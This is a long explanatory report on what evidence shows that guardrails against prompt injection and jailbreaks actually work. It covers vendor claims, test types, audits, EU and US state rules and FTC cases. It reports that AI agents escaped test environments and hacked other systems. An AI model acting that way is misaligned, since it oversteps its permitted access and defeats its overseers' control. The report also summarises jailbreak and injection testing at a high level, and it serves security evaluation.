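A buyer can ask which test a claim comes from, then narrow the claim to what that test showed. This takes some work because claims tend to get stronger as people repeat them. Suppose the engineers who build a guardrail report that its integration suite passes. A product manager writes in the release notes that the new version passed all its security tests. The marketing team sees "injection" in some of the test names and describes the product as "tested against prompt injection". A salesperson then tells the company with the e-mail assistant that it will be "protected against prompt injection". Nobody lies, and each version is only a little stronger than the one before, but the engineers had shown only that the program holds a harmless message when the guardrail returns "block".

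In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells buyers to beware of any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection, and to look for vendors who understand how they reduce it. This quickly rules out some vendors, but a guardrail that catches one stored attack in ten also reduces prompt injection, so buyers still have to ask how much a product reduces it and against which attackers.

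### What buyers usually see

A sales demonstration is often close to a plumbing test. The presenter sends a well-known prompt injection and the guardrail blocks it, which shows that the guardrail is connected and detects one message the vendor chose.

According to Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*, the vendor then tends to report an accuracy of 95–98% and offer a trial with samples from open-source datasets, many of them obvious attacks. It may also point to its results on well-known independent benchmarks. Customers can try their own attacks, but many don't know how to write realistic ones and ask the vendor for advice, so the vendor shapes that test too.

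Mindgard has an interest in this criticism because it offers a service for testing guardrails, announced in TechIntelPro's *Mindgard Launches GuardBuster for AI Guardrail Testing* (2026). Mindgard says it has yet to see a guardrail that adaptive attacks cannot bypass, which is consistent with what Nasr and colleagues found. But its comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal goes too far, because Volkswagen wrote software to recognise the official test, whereas a guardrail vendor can get an inflated score without intending to.

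Public buyers provide less partisan evidence. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 completed AI FactSheets, forms with 23 open questions that vendors fill in for American state and local governments. The products included many kinds of AI system, such as chatbots and tools for reviewing permits, not safeguards in particular. Vendors gave no performance results in 21 of the forms, though in 18 of those they named a metric. Others gave figures such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a public dataset, so an outsider could not have repeated the tests. One vendor answered the performance question by stating how much time its product saved on writing reports.

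Officials often fall back on certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO standards, which cover an organisation's general practices rather than how its model behaves. Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms work better for starting a conversation, because even a vague answer at least gives the buyer something to ask about.

### What a complete claim states

A complete claim has nine parts. The right-hand column shows what a tester might report about the e-mail assistant.

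| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm prevented | An outsider changes a supplier's bank details or obtains a contract |
| Threat model | The outsider can e-mail the accounts department and has a copy of the guardrail to practise on |
| System and version | The whole assistant, with guardrail version 4.1 at its default threshold |
| Source of the attacks | An outside tester wrote them and revised them after each failure |
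| Budget | Five working days |
| Independent scenarios | 40, each with a different goal or route |
| False positive rate | 3.5% of 2,000 ordinary messages from the company's own mail |
| Who ran and paid for the test | The outside tester ran it and the buyer paid |
| What would require a new test | A new model, tool or guardrail version, or a newly published kind of attack |

If a vendor leaves out any of these, the buyer can easily misread the result. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) shows how much the system and version matter. Its researchers planted instructions in legal contracts, tried eleven existing guardrails on them, and concluded that none was usable for this purpose. Some guardrails flagged nearly every contract and others almost none, and the score a guardrail gave a contract with a planted instruction depended heavily on the score it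 gave the same contract without the instruction. Version 2 of Protect AI's guardrail had a false positive rate more than ten times that of version 1. All the planted instructions concerned a single question about service levels, so the guardrails might do better against other attacks. But a law firm that had relied on good results for version 1, or on a benchmark of chat messages, would have overestimated how well the guardrail would work on its contracts.

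The description of the system should also make clear which part stopped the attacks. If the model would have refused anyway, the guardrail added no protection. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on how much protection guardrails add beyond the model's own refusals, cites work in which outsiders used clues such as response times to distinguish a guardrail's block from a model's refusal. Anyone who runs the system can read the logs, so a vendor should be able to provide this information.

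The source of the attacks can change a result even more. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI study, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as those that work more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations guided by experts. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) and 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%) were universal. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (2%) and 231 (46%). A vendor that reported only the random search would have given a rate 12 to 26 times lower than the expert-guided search found for the same model.

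Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and their wording is a good model for other testers. They name the models, the week of the test and the kinds of technique they used, explain that they left out attacks that adapt to the target, and state that the result "does not guarantee security". If the 1,000 random combinations they tested were a fair sample, then by the 3/n rule no more than about 0.3% of all combinations would work. But the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 could still work.

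The same report measures security by the cost of an attack. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Computer Weekly reports that testers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. A buyer can compare such figures with what an attacker stands to gain. The figures apply only to attackers who start from scratch, since someone who copies a working jailbreak needs almost no time or money.

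Funding matters even when the tester is independent. IT Brief Australia's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026) reports that a testing company's white paper on guardrails had support from F5, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. The last two sell guardrails. The paper's advice may still be sound, but a buyer should know about this support before using the paper to choose a product.

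SecureIQLab is more open about such matters in its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). It published the plan before testing began and included sections on funding, vendors' disputes and opting out. The plan separates an initial smoke test, which quickly checks that a product is running, from the attacks, and it includes tests for false positives. SecureIQLab describes the work as non-commissioned and lists 32 scenarios. But the plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents, so a buyer would learn little from a good result about how well a product controls an e-mail assistant's tools.

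The last part of a claim is easy to forget because a result can become outdated even if the product doesn't change. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists outside developments among the reasons to test again, such as new software for building agents or newly discovered ways around safeguards.

### The strongest sentence each kind of evidence supports

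The table below assumes that each test went well and that the tester reported it honestly. The figures are invented.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Connection checks | "In version 4.1, the program sent the guardrail every test message on the five routes we listed and obeyed every verdict." | The guardrail misses most attacks |
| Static score | "The guardrail blocked 99% of these 1,200 stored attacks and 0.4% of these 5,000 harmless messages." | The developers had tuned it on similar attacks |
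| Held-out score | "The guardrail blocked 92% of 300 attacks that its developers had never seen." | An attacker who revises failed messages gets through |
| Adaptive test | "With the guardrail on, a skilled tester with a copy of the product achieved 18 of 40 goals in five days, compared with 30 without it." | A better or more patient attacker would achieve more |
| Records from use | "In six months and two million messages, we found no successful attack, and we checked every change of bank details by phone." | Few competent attackers tried |

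No kind of evidence here replaces the ones above it. An adaptive test does not show whether a customer's copy of the program runs the guardrail, so the customer still needs connection checks. A poor adaptive test can also be less informative than a good static one, as Ma and colleagues found with DataFilter.

For a deterministic control, connection checks that cover every route can support a much stronger claim, such as "The assistant cannot send a contract to an outsider, whatever the model does."

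### "Blocks 99% of prompt injections"

Suppose a vendor advertises a guardrail that "blocks 99% of prompt injections, validated by 400 automated tests". Most readers would conclude that the vendor tried 400 attacks and the guardrail blocked 396 of them. Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* (2026) suggests five questions for a buyer in this position, on what the figure measures, adaptive attacks, the buyer's own environment, independent validation and testing after deployment. These are sensible, but a buyer also needs to know how many of the attacks were really different and what the attacker could see. A fuller list would be:

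1. What do the 400 tests send, and what counts as a pass?
2. Did the 99% come from those tests? If not, how many different attacks did it come from?
3. Had the developers seen those attacks, or similar ones, before the test?
4. Which version and threshold did they test, and do customers get the same ones?
5. How often did the guardrail block harmless messages, and what were the messages like?
6. Did anyone revise the attacks that failed? If so, what could they see, and how long did they have?
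7. How often did the same attacks succeed with the guardrail off?
8. Who ran the test, and who paid?

The vendor replies that the 400 tests are its integration suite. Of these, 380 send a harmless marker and check that the program acts on the verdict. The other 20 use real injections that an earlier version missed. All 400 pass because the vendor doesn't release a version until they do.

The 99% comes from a separate static test, in which version 4.1 blocked 1,188 of 1,200 stored injections. The vendor had made these by rewording 60 originals from public collections 20 times each, and it had used the same collections to train the guardrail. The 12 misses came from three of the originals, so 1% of attempts succeeded, but 5% of the originals got through in at least one wording. With only 60 originals, the 95% interval for the 5% figure runs from about 1% to 14%, and it applies only to attacks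 like these. The guardrail also blocked 20 of 5,000 harmless customer-service chats (0.4%). Nobody had revised the failed attacks or run them with the guardrail off.

The vendor has evidence for this claim:

> In our own test, version 4.1 of the safeguard blocked 1,188 of 1,200 stored injections, which we made by rewording 60 originals from collections we also used for training. For three of the originals, at least one reworded version got through. At the same threshold, the safeguard wrongly blocked 0.4% of 5,000 customer-service chats. We have not measured how the system performs without the safeguard or tested the safeguard against attackers who adapt. A separate suite of 400 tests checks that the safeguard is connected.

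This would not fit on a banner, but "blocked 99% of 1,200 known injections in our own test" would, and it is true.

The buyer then runs the guardrail on 2,000 ordinary messages from its accounts department, and it quarantines 70 (3.5%). An outside tester attacks a copy of the assistant in 40 scenarios, with five days for each set-up, and succeeds in 30 with the guardrail off and 18 with it on. The company can now say that the guardrail lowered this tester's success rate from 75% to 45%, and that it would quarantine about 175 ordinary messages on a day with 5,000. The guardrail helps, but not enough to rely on for payments, so the company would still need ordinary code that requires an employee to approve each change of bank details.

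### The UK institute's principles

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out a fuller procedure for developers of the most advanced models. It covers safeguards against misuse, where a user tries to get harmful information or actions from a model. The institute recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so, with a description of the attackers and any assumptions.
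2. List the safeguards in the deployed system. Some stop a person with access from getting harmful behaviour, some keep the person out altogether, and others keep the safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, for example from people attacking the system, static datasets or automated attacks. Outside organisations should collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people will find new jailbreaks.
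5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why. The institute favours showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

Attack tests supply most of the evidence for the third step. Connection checks show that the safeguards on the developer's list are the same ones that the testers attacked and customers have. These checks also belong in the regular reassessment, because an update can disconnect a safeguard even if no attacker has beaten it.

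A vendor of guardrails could follow the same steps on a smaller scale. The last step is the hardest, because a developer can document everything and still have no principled way to decide what is enough. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which the AI Security Institute published in May 2025, says that developers need thresholds that connect a test result to a level of risk. The institute had already helped to write a worked example.

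### An example safety case

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a British defence standard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could help a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a set amount to the expected harm.

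First, a red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how much time each member needs to evade the safeguards for each additional request. It pays contractors a bonus for success and gives them no shares in the company, so that they try hard. It measures the delay from account bans separately, because constantly banning the red team would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks.

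The developer then puts the times into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. Evading the safeguards for those r requests takes another E(r) days. The model assumes that the novice makes the same progress as before, only later:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after a given time, with or without safeguards. At ten requests a day, for example, 200 requests take 20 days. If evasion adds 100 days, the novice needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success, and many would give up first. The developer averages the chance of success over how long people are likely to persist, then multiplies that average by the expected number of attempts and the damage from each success. Subtracting the harm expected without the assistant gives the assistant's contribution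 to the risk.

Testing continues after release, and the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month if the estimated risk is on track to exceed the limit. In a simulation with example figures, the risk crossed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough.

Attack tests support the claim that the evaluation does not overestimate the safeguards. Connection checks bear on the claims that the tested safeguards were no stronger than those in the released product and that the safeguards will stay in place. For the first of these, Clymer and colleagues rely on a description of the only difference, which is how often the developer patches known jailbreaks. For the second, they cite the developer's commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be able and willing to remove the safeguards.

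This evidence is not enough for a real product, because a safeguard can stop working without anyone removing it, as Copilot's rule on confidential e-mails did. A developer should support both claims with results from an integration suite that it runs on the released system. If the suite fails, the red team's results no longer apply to the system customers are using.

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, many of which come from experts' estimates. They also acknowledge that the method is hard to apply when an attacker needs only a few requests. The e-mail assistant is such a case, because one successful message could redirect a payment the same day, and a month would be far too long to respond. The company could still use the method's structure. It might claim that no outsider can change a supplier's bank details, based on three premises: every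 tool that could do so requires approval, employees reject fraudulent changes, and the approval rule stays on. Connection checks would support the first and third premises, but the company would have to test the second by sending employees realistic fraudulent requests.

### Why vendors say less, and what buyers can ask for

Vendors have reasons for publishing so little. Adaptive testing takes skilled people, and a company that releases a new version every two weeks cannot hire them for every release. Results also go out of date, as happened when Anthropic changed Claude Code soon after the Trajectory Labs test. Publishing successful attacks may help criminals until the vendor has fixed the weakness. Vendors in the study by Kuehnert and colleagues also worried about competitors and how readers would interpret public answers.

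A vendor can reasonably skip a test because of its cost, but that doesn't justify making a claim that only the test could support. The vendor can run a thorough adaptive test on major versions and a cheaper automated one in between. Timm and colleagues estimated low costs, which suggests that a basic search for jailbreaks is affordable once someone has built the tools. Adaptive test results go out of date, as static scores do, and the vendor can address this by giving the date and version.

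Publishing the text of an attack is much more likely to help attackers than publishing its result. A tester can tell a buyer how many scenarios it tried, with what access and for how long, without sharing working attacks. Timm and colleagues published their totals and abridged examples but gave the full transcripts only to the affected companies. Keeping a defence's design secret also has some value, as it did for MELON. But disclosure is the smaller problem for a product that usually fails even against attackers who don't know its design.

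Confidential testing addresses most of these concerns. The vendor hires an outside tester and shows the full report to serious buyers who agree not to share it. The vendor could still commission several tests and show only the most favorable one, so the buyer should ask for a list of every outside test in the past year.

A bounty pays anyone who finds a way past the safeguard. It keeps working after the product's release and attracts people with different skills. Clymer and colleagues include one in their example, and in September 2025 the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre published work on adapting software flaw reporting to AI safeguards. A bounty with no winners is weak evidence if the prize was small or few people tried, so the vendor should publish the prize and the number of participants.

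A test on the buyer's own system gives the most direct evidence, because it includes the company's mail, tools and permissions. The terms of some guardrail services restrict this kind of testing, so the buyer should get the vendor's consent before signing the contract. A small company that cannot afford five days of a skilled tester's time can still run connection checks and measure false positives on its own mail for very little money. If it cannot get an adaptive test from anyone, it should assume that a determined attacker can get past the guardrail, and give the assistant only permissions whose misuse the company could tolerate.

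## What do auditors and regulators accept as proof that a safeguard works?

Auditors and regulators mostly accept evidence that a company has the safeguards and procedures it describes. Few require proof that a safeguard withstands an attacker. The clearest exception is the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models, which requires signatories to test their safeguards under attack.

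### NIST's three questions

Auditors call any safeguard a control. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the procedures that federal agencies use to assess their security controls. Its *Guide for Assessing the Security Controls in Federal Information Systems* (SP 800-53A) has assessors determine whether each control is "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the wider process that includes these assessments, uses the same wording.

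Connection checks can show that the e-mail assistant's guardrail is implemented correctly, meaning that the approved version is running in blocking mode on every route. They also cover most of what "operating as intended" means, since they show that the program holds a message whenever the guardrail returns "block".

Whether the guardrail produces the desired outcome depends on the written requirement. If the requirement is to screen all incoming mail for injections, screening alone satisfies it, and connection checks are enough to answer all three questions. But if the requirement is that no outsider can use an e-mail to change a supplier's bank details, someone has to test the guardrail by attempting such a change.

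NIST's procedures allow attack tests but don't guarantee them. Pillitteri's abstract for the current revision describes them as customisable and easy to fit to an organisation's risk tolerance. According to *RMF Assess Step*, a guide from the compliance vendor The Art of Service, assessors can examine documents, interview staff or test the control. An interview with the engineer who installed the guardrail would not reveal how many attacks it misses. NIST discourages such shortcuts. Its summary, reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, states that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork" to get through an audit.

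### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

A private buyer is more likely to receive a SOC 2 report. The supplier describes its own system and controls, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the opinion covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountants' tests and results.

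Suppose the guardrail vendor describes one of its controls as "the service screens every customer message with the injection classifier". For a Type 1 report, the accountants might read the design documents and look at the settings. For a Type 2 report, they might also pick 25 days from the past year and check the logs to see that the classifier ran on each. This is better evidence that the classifier is connected than the vendor's own integration suite, because an outsider has looked at the live service over a long period. But "operated effectively" here means that the control ran as described, so a classifier that missed most attacks on all 25 days could still meet that standard.

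The SOC 2 criteria mention penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system, as one way for a company to evaluate its controls, but do not require it. In an ordinary penetration test, the testers tend to look for flaws in servers and access rights, and may never try to find wording that gets past a classifier.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A certification body audits the organisation, returns for yearly checks and repeats the full audit after three years. The standard requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems, but largely lets it choose the tests. A vendor that tests with its integration suite could therefore hold the same certificate as one that tests with five days of adaptive attacks.

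Some officials in the study by Kuehnert and colleagues accepted these documents when a vendor had no performance results. Officials who do this learn something about the company but very little about the product. A buyer can get more out of a Type 2 report by checking whether it lists a control that describes the guardrail. If it doesn't, the accountants did not assess the guardrail.

### What five sets of rules require

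| Rule | Applies from | Must the developer test safeguards against attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | The system must resist attacks, but the article prescribes no test |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | July 2025, for companies that sign | Yes |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Only if the developer's own framework promises it |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Only if the developer's own framework promises it |
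| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028, for frameworks and audits | Only if the developer's own framework promises it, but an outside auditor checks |

Article 15 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in machinery. An assistant for an accounts department would probably fall outside it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter what they do. Providers must also take measures, "where appropriate", against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. This description fits prompt injection, although the article does not use the term.

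This requirement concerns results, so installing a safeguard should not be enough to comply. If a hiring system follows instructions hidden in a CV, its provider could hardly call it resilient, however well the guardrail is connected. But the article does not describe the attacker or specify how much effort the system must withstand. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they have no matching duty to declare an attack success rate. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms to machine-learning research.

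Without a prescribed test, compliance could come to mean only having the right documents. *Article 15*, a guide to demonstrating compliance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, begins with yes-or-no checks. One is whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded", so a static test with a terrible result would pass.

Providers have time to prepare for Article 15 of the EU AI Act. It applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under one annex and from 2 August 2028 to those under another, according to *Article 15* on a website about the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

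### The EU's code for the most advanced models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which companies can use for many tasks. For the most advanced models, Article 55 requires the provider to conduct and document adversarial testing. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that providers may comply in other ways. The code's safety chapter is relevant only to what the European Commission calls a "small number of providers". The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be between five and 15.

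The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. Signatories must assess this with at least state-of-the-art techniques, considering how far the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. A developer would need connection checks, attack tests and a plan for retesting to cover all these requirements.

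The testing also has to be more thorough when the case for releasing a model depends more on its safeguards. If a developer admits that its model could help someone build a weapon but argues that classifiers will block the requests, it has to test those classifiers thoroughly. It needs less evidence that the classifiers work if the model lacks the knowledge to help.

Several of the code's conditions would improve any adaptive test. Where appropriate, testers get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so they can measure what the safeguards add. The code suggests that 20 business days or more is enough for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must take part unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. The developer must also give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples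 of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see some of what the testers sent.

The code is vaguer about how strong the attacker should be. For theft of a model, it describes one type of outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. For misuse, the testers must match the abilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", and the developer writes that scenario. The code also gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust".

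The chapter also covers a narrow range of harms. All signatories must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. They must also look for other risks of similar scale, which would not include a fraudulent change to one supplier's bank details. So a developer could probably follow the whole chapter without testing an e-mail assistant for prompt injection.

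The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such testing because of its exemption for research, The Next Web reported in October. The Commission has apparently not yet ruled on whether any developer's evidence about a safeguard was good enough.

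### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Most of the relevant duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

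California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". Before releasing a model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and report how far outside evaluators were involved. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

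Read literally, this would let a developer promise only connection checks, as long as it described them honestly. A developer that promises attack tests has to carry them out, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles of AI governance and finds only partial or vague alignment.

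New York's law covers the same ten subjects but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties for violations, including a developer's failure to comply with its own framework, of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones.

The version the legislature first passed was stricter about evidence. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, developers would have had to implement appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm and record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. The amended text replaced these duties with the framework and the published summaries. A developer can state in a summary that a safeguard performed well without giving outsiders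 a way to check.

Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes third-party assessment under the California and New York laws as only a "self-described policy commitment". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted audits in those laws too, but the final versions did not include them.

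Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result of the audit. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid taking notes or making copies. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

However, the auditor's task is narrow. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for an "audit of compliance" with its requirements. In the audit report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Latham & Watkins list the same contents for the law as signed. The audit clause does not require the auditor to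 attack a safeguard. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) welcomes a shift towards showing that a developer's processes are "actually operating as intended". That matches NIST's second question but does not cover whether the processes produce the desired outcome.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outsiders will attack its safeguards for ten days before each release, and that managers will review the results. The auditor would check that the outsiders had ten days and that the managers held the review. If the framework set no limit on how many attacks may succeed, the auditor could find that the developer had complied even if the outsiders achieved every goal and the managers released the model anyway.

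Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because compliance firms may lack AI safety expertise and safety researchers may lack auditing experience. It suggests considering firms that already do SOC 2 work. If those firms do most of the audits, their reports will probably resemble SOC 2 Type 2 reports.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two developers gave outsiders more access than any of the state laws require. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

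OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access could help show both whether a safeguard is connected and whether it works. An embedded assessor may be able to see whether the safeguards a red team attacked are the ones customers get, and which part of the system stopped each attack. An outsider who can only send messages to the finished product has to guess. METR's August investigation of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had already shown the value of examining a system from the inside.

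Anthropic's METR assessors have less power than the bank examiners it compares them to. Those examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks, work for an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only report what it finds, subject to redaction. Redactions may be necessary where a report describes a working attack, but readers cannot tell how much a missing passage would have changed the conclusion. Delays in publication also matter, because a safeguard may have changed before the public learns of a weakness. Under the EU code, a signatory's disclosure procedure for outside evaluators cannot block publication for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional circumstances.

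### Action against overstated claims

A regulator can also act after a sale if a product does not do what the seller claimed. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Evolv Technologies, whose AI-powered scanners screened people for weapons in more than 800 schools. The agency alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items.

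In October 2022, according to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The setting that caught more knives also stopped more laptops and water bottles, and a guardrail's threshold involves the same trade-off.

The complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, alleged that the scanners detected only metal and that calling them weapons detectors was "solely a marketing distinction". However many times a salesperson carried a handgun through one, the alarm would have shown only that the scanner was on and reacted to a large metal object.

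Evolv agreed to a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. The proposed order would ban it from misrepresenting its products' detection rates, false alarm rates, and "testing, or the results of any testing". Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* notes that the BBC had earlier found Evolv's statements about testing and approval by the UK government to be untrue.

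A smaller case is closer to AI safeguards because it involved a claim about resisting attackers. IntelliVision claimed that nobody could fool its face-recognition software with a photo or video. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* describes the problem more specifically as a lack of testing. IntelliVision had also advertised that it trained the software on millions of faces, but it had allegedly used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. A guardrail vendor that rewords 60 attacks into 1,200 and counts them all as separate attacks would be making a similar mistake. The FTC later finalized its order against IntelliVision.

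In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which sold a detector for AI-written text. The detector "did no better than a coin toss", according to an official quoted by the FTC. Workado had allegedly built it to classify academic writing but sold it for text of all kinds. The FTC says the final order requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any effectiveness claim when it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence.

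The FTC brought three cases over AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026, against Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave, according to DLA Piper (2026). None concerned a product that protects AI systems, and no regulator appears to have acted against a guardrail vendor for exaggerating how well its product resists attack. The principle in the Workado order would readily apply to a claim such as "blocks 99% of prompt injections", but it is less clear whether the FTC would accept a static test as competent evidence for that claim.

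### Have connection tests misled anyone?

There is little documented evidence, and apparently no published case in which a buyer or regulator accepted passing integration tests as proof that a safeguard worked and the safeguard then missed an attack.

None of the nearest cases shows a safeguard failing after people took a connection test as proof that it worked. If the FTC's allegations were right, Evolv misled schools, but through its advertising rather than a test. People, mostly testers and reviewers, did mistakenly draw conclusions about antivirus products from the EICAR test file, but nobody has traced an infection to that mistake. Kuehnert and colleagues found public officials relying on general certificates, but did not follow the products to see whether any failed. Copilot's rule on confidential e-mails had the opposite problem, a fault that a good connection test would have caught.

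Cases of misled buyers would be hard to find even if they were common. Companies rarely publish the evidence behind a purchase. After an attack, they are more likely to describe what the attacker did than what a salesperson told them, and some never notice the attack. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how often buyers are misled. For now, the argument for distinguishing plumbing tests from efficacy evidence rests on logic and experiments rather than on documented cases.

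### The case for process rules

Regulators have good reasons to require procedures rather than results. An official with no experience of attacking AI systems can check that a dated test report exists and covers the released version, and two officials would probably agree. The result of an adaptive attack depends heavily on who carries it out, so a fine based on an attack success rate would lead to long disputes about whether the testers were too skilled or not skilled enough.

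Rules that require a testing procedure also last longer than rules that name specific attacks. A law that listed the best-known jailbreaks of 2026 would be out of date before the first Illinois audit, and developers would train their safeguards on the list. A duty to test against attackers who adapt would not need rewriting each time someone found a new technique. Procedural rules can still become outdated, though. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California can amend its law fairly easily but Congress can take years. The advocacy group therefore wants any federal version to let an agency change what the frameworks must cover.

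Process rules are also a good way to find missing safeguards. The New York legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers provided consistent and sufficient information. Without that information, a regulator cannot tell whether a company has a weak safeguard or none. The regulator can find out by requesting documents, without needing a team to attack the system.

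These arguments are strong, but they do not justify rules that developers can satisfy with connection checks alone. A rule could require an outside team to attack the released version for 20 days, with and without the safeguards, and to report how many goals it achieved. An auditor could verify all of this from contracts, access records and version numbers, without judging whether the result was good enough. The developer would still have to justify releasing the model, but regulators and the public would have a figure to weigh that justification against.

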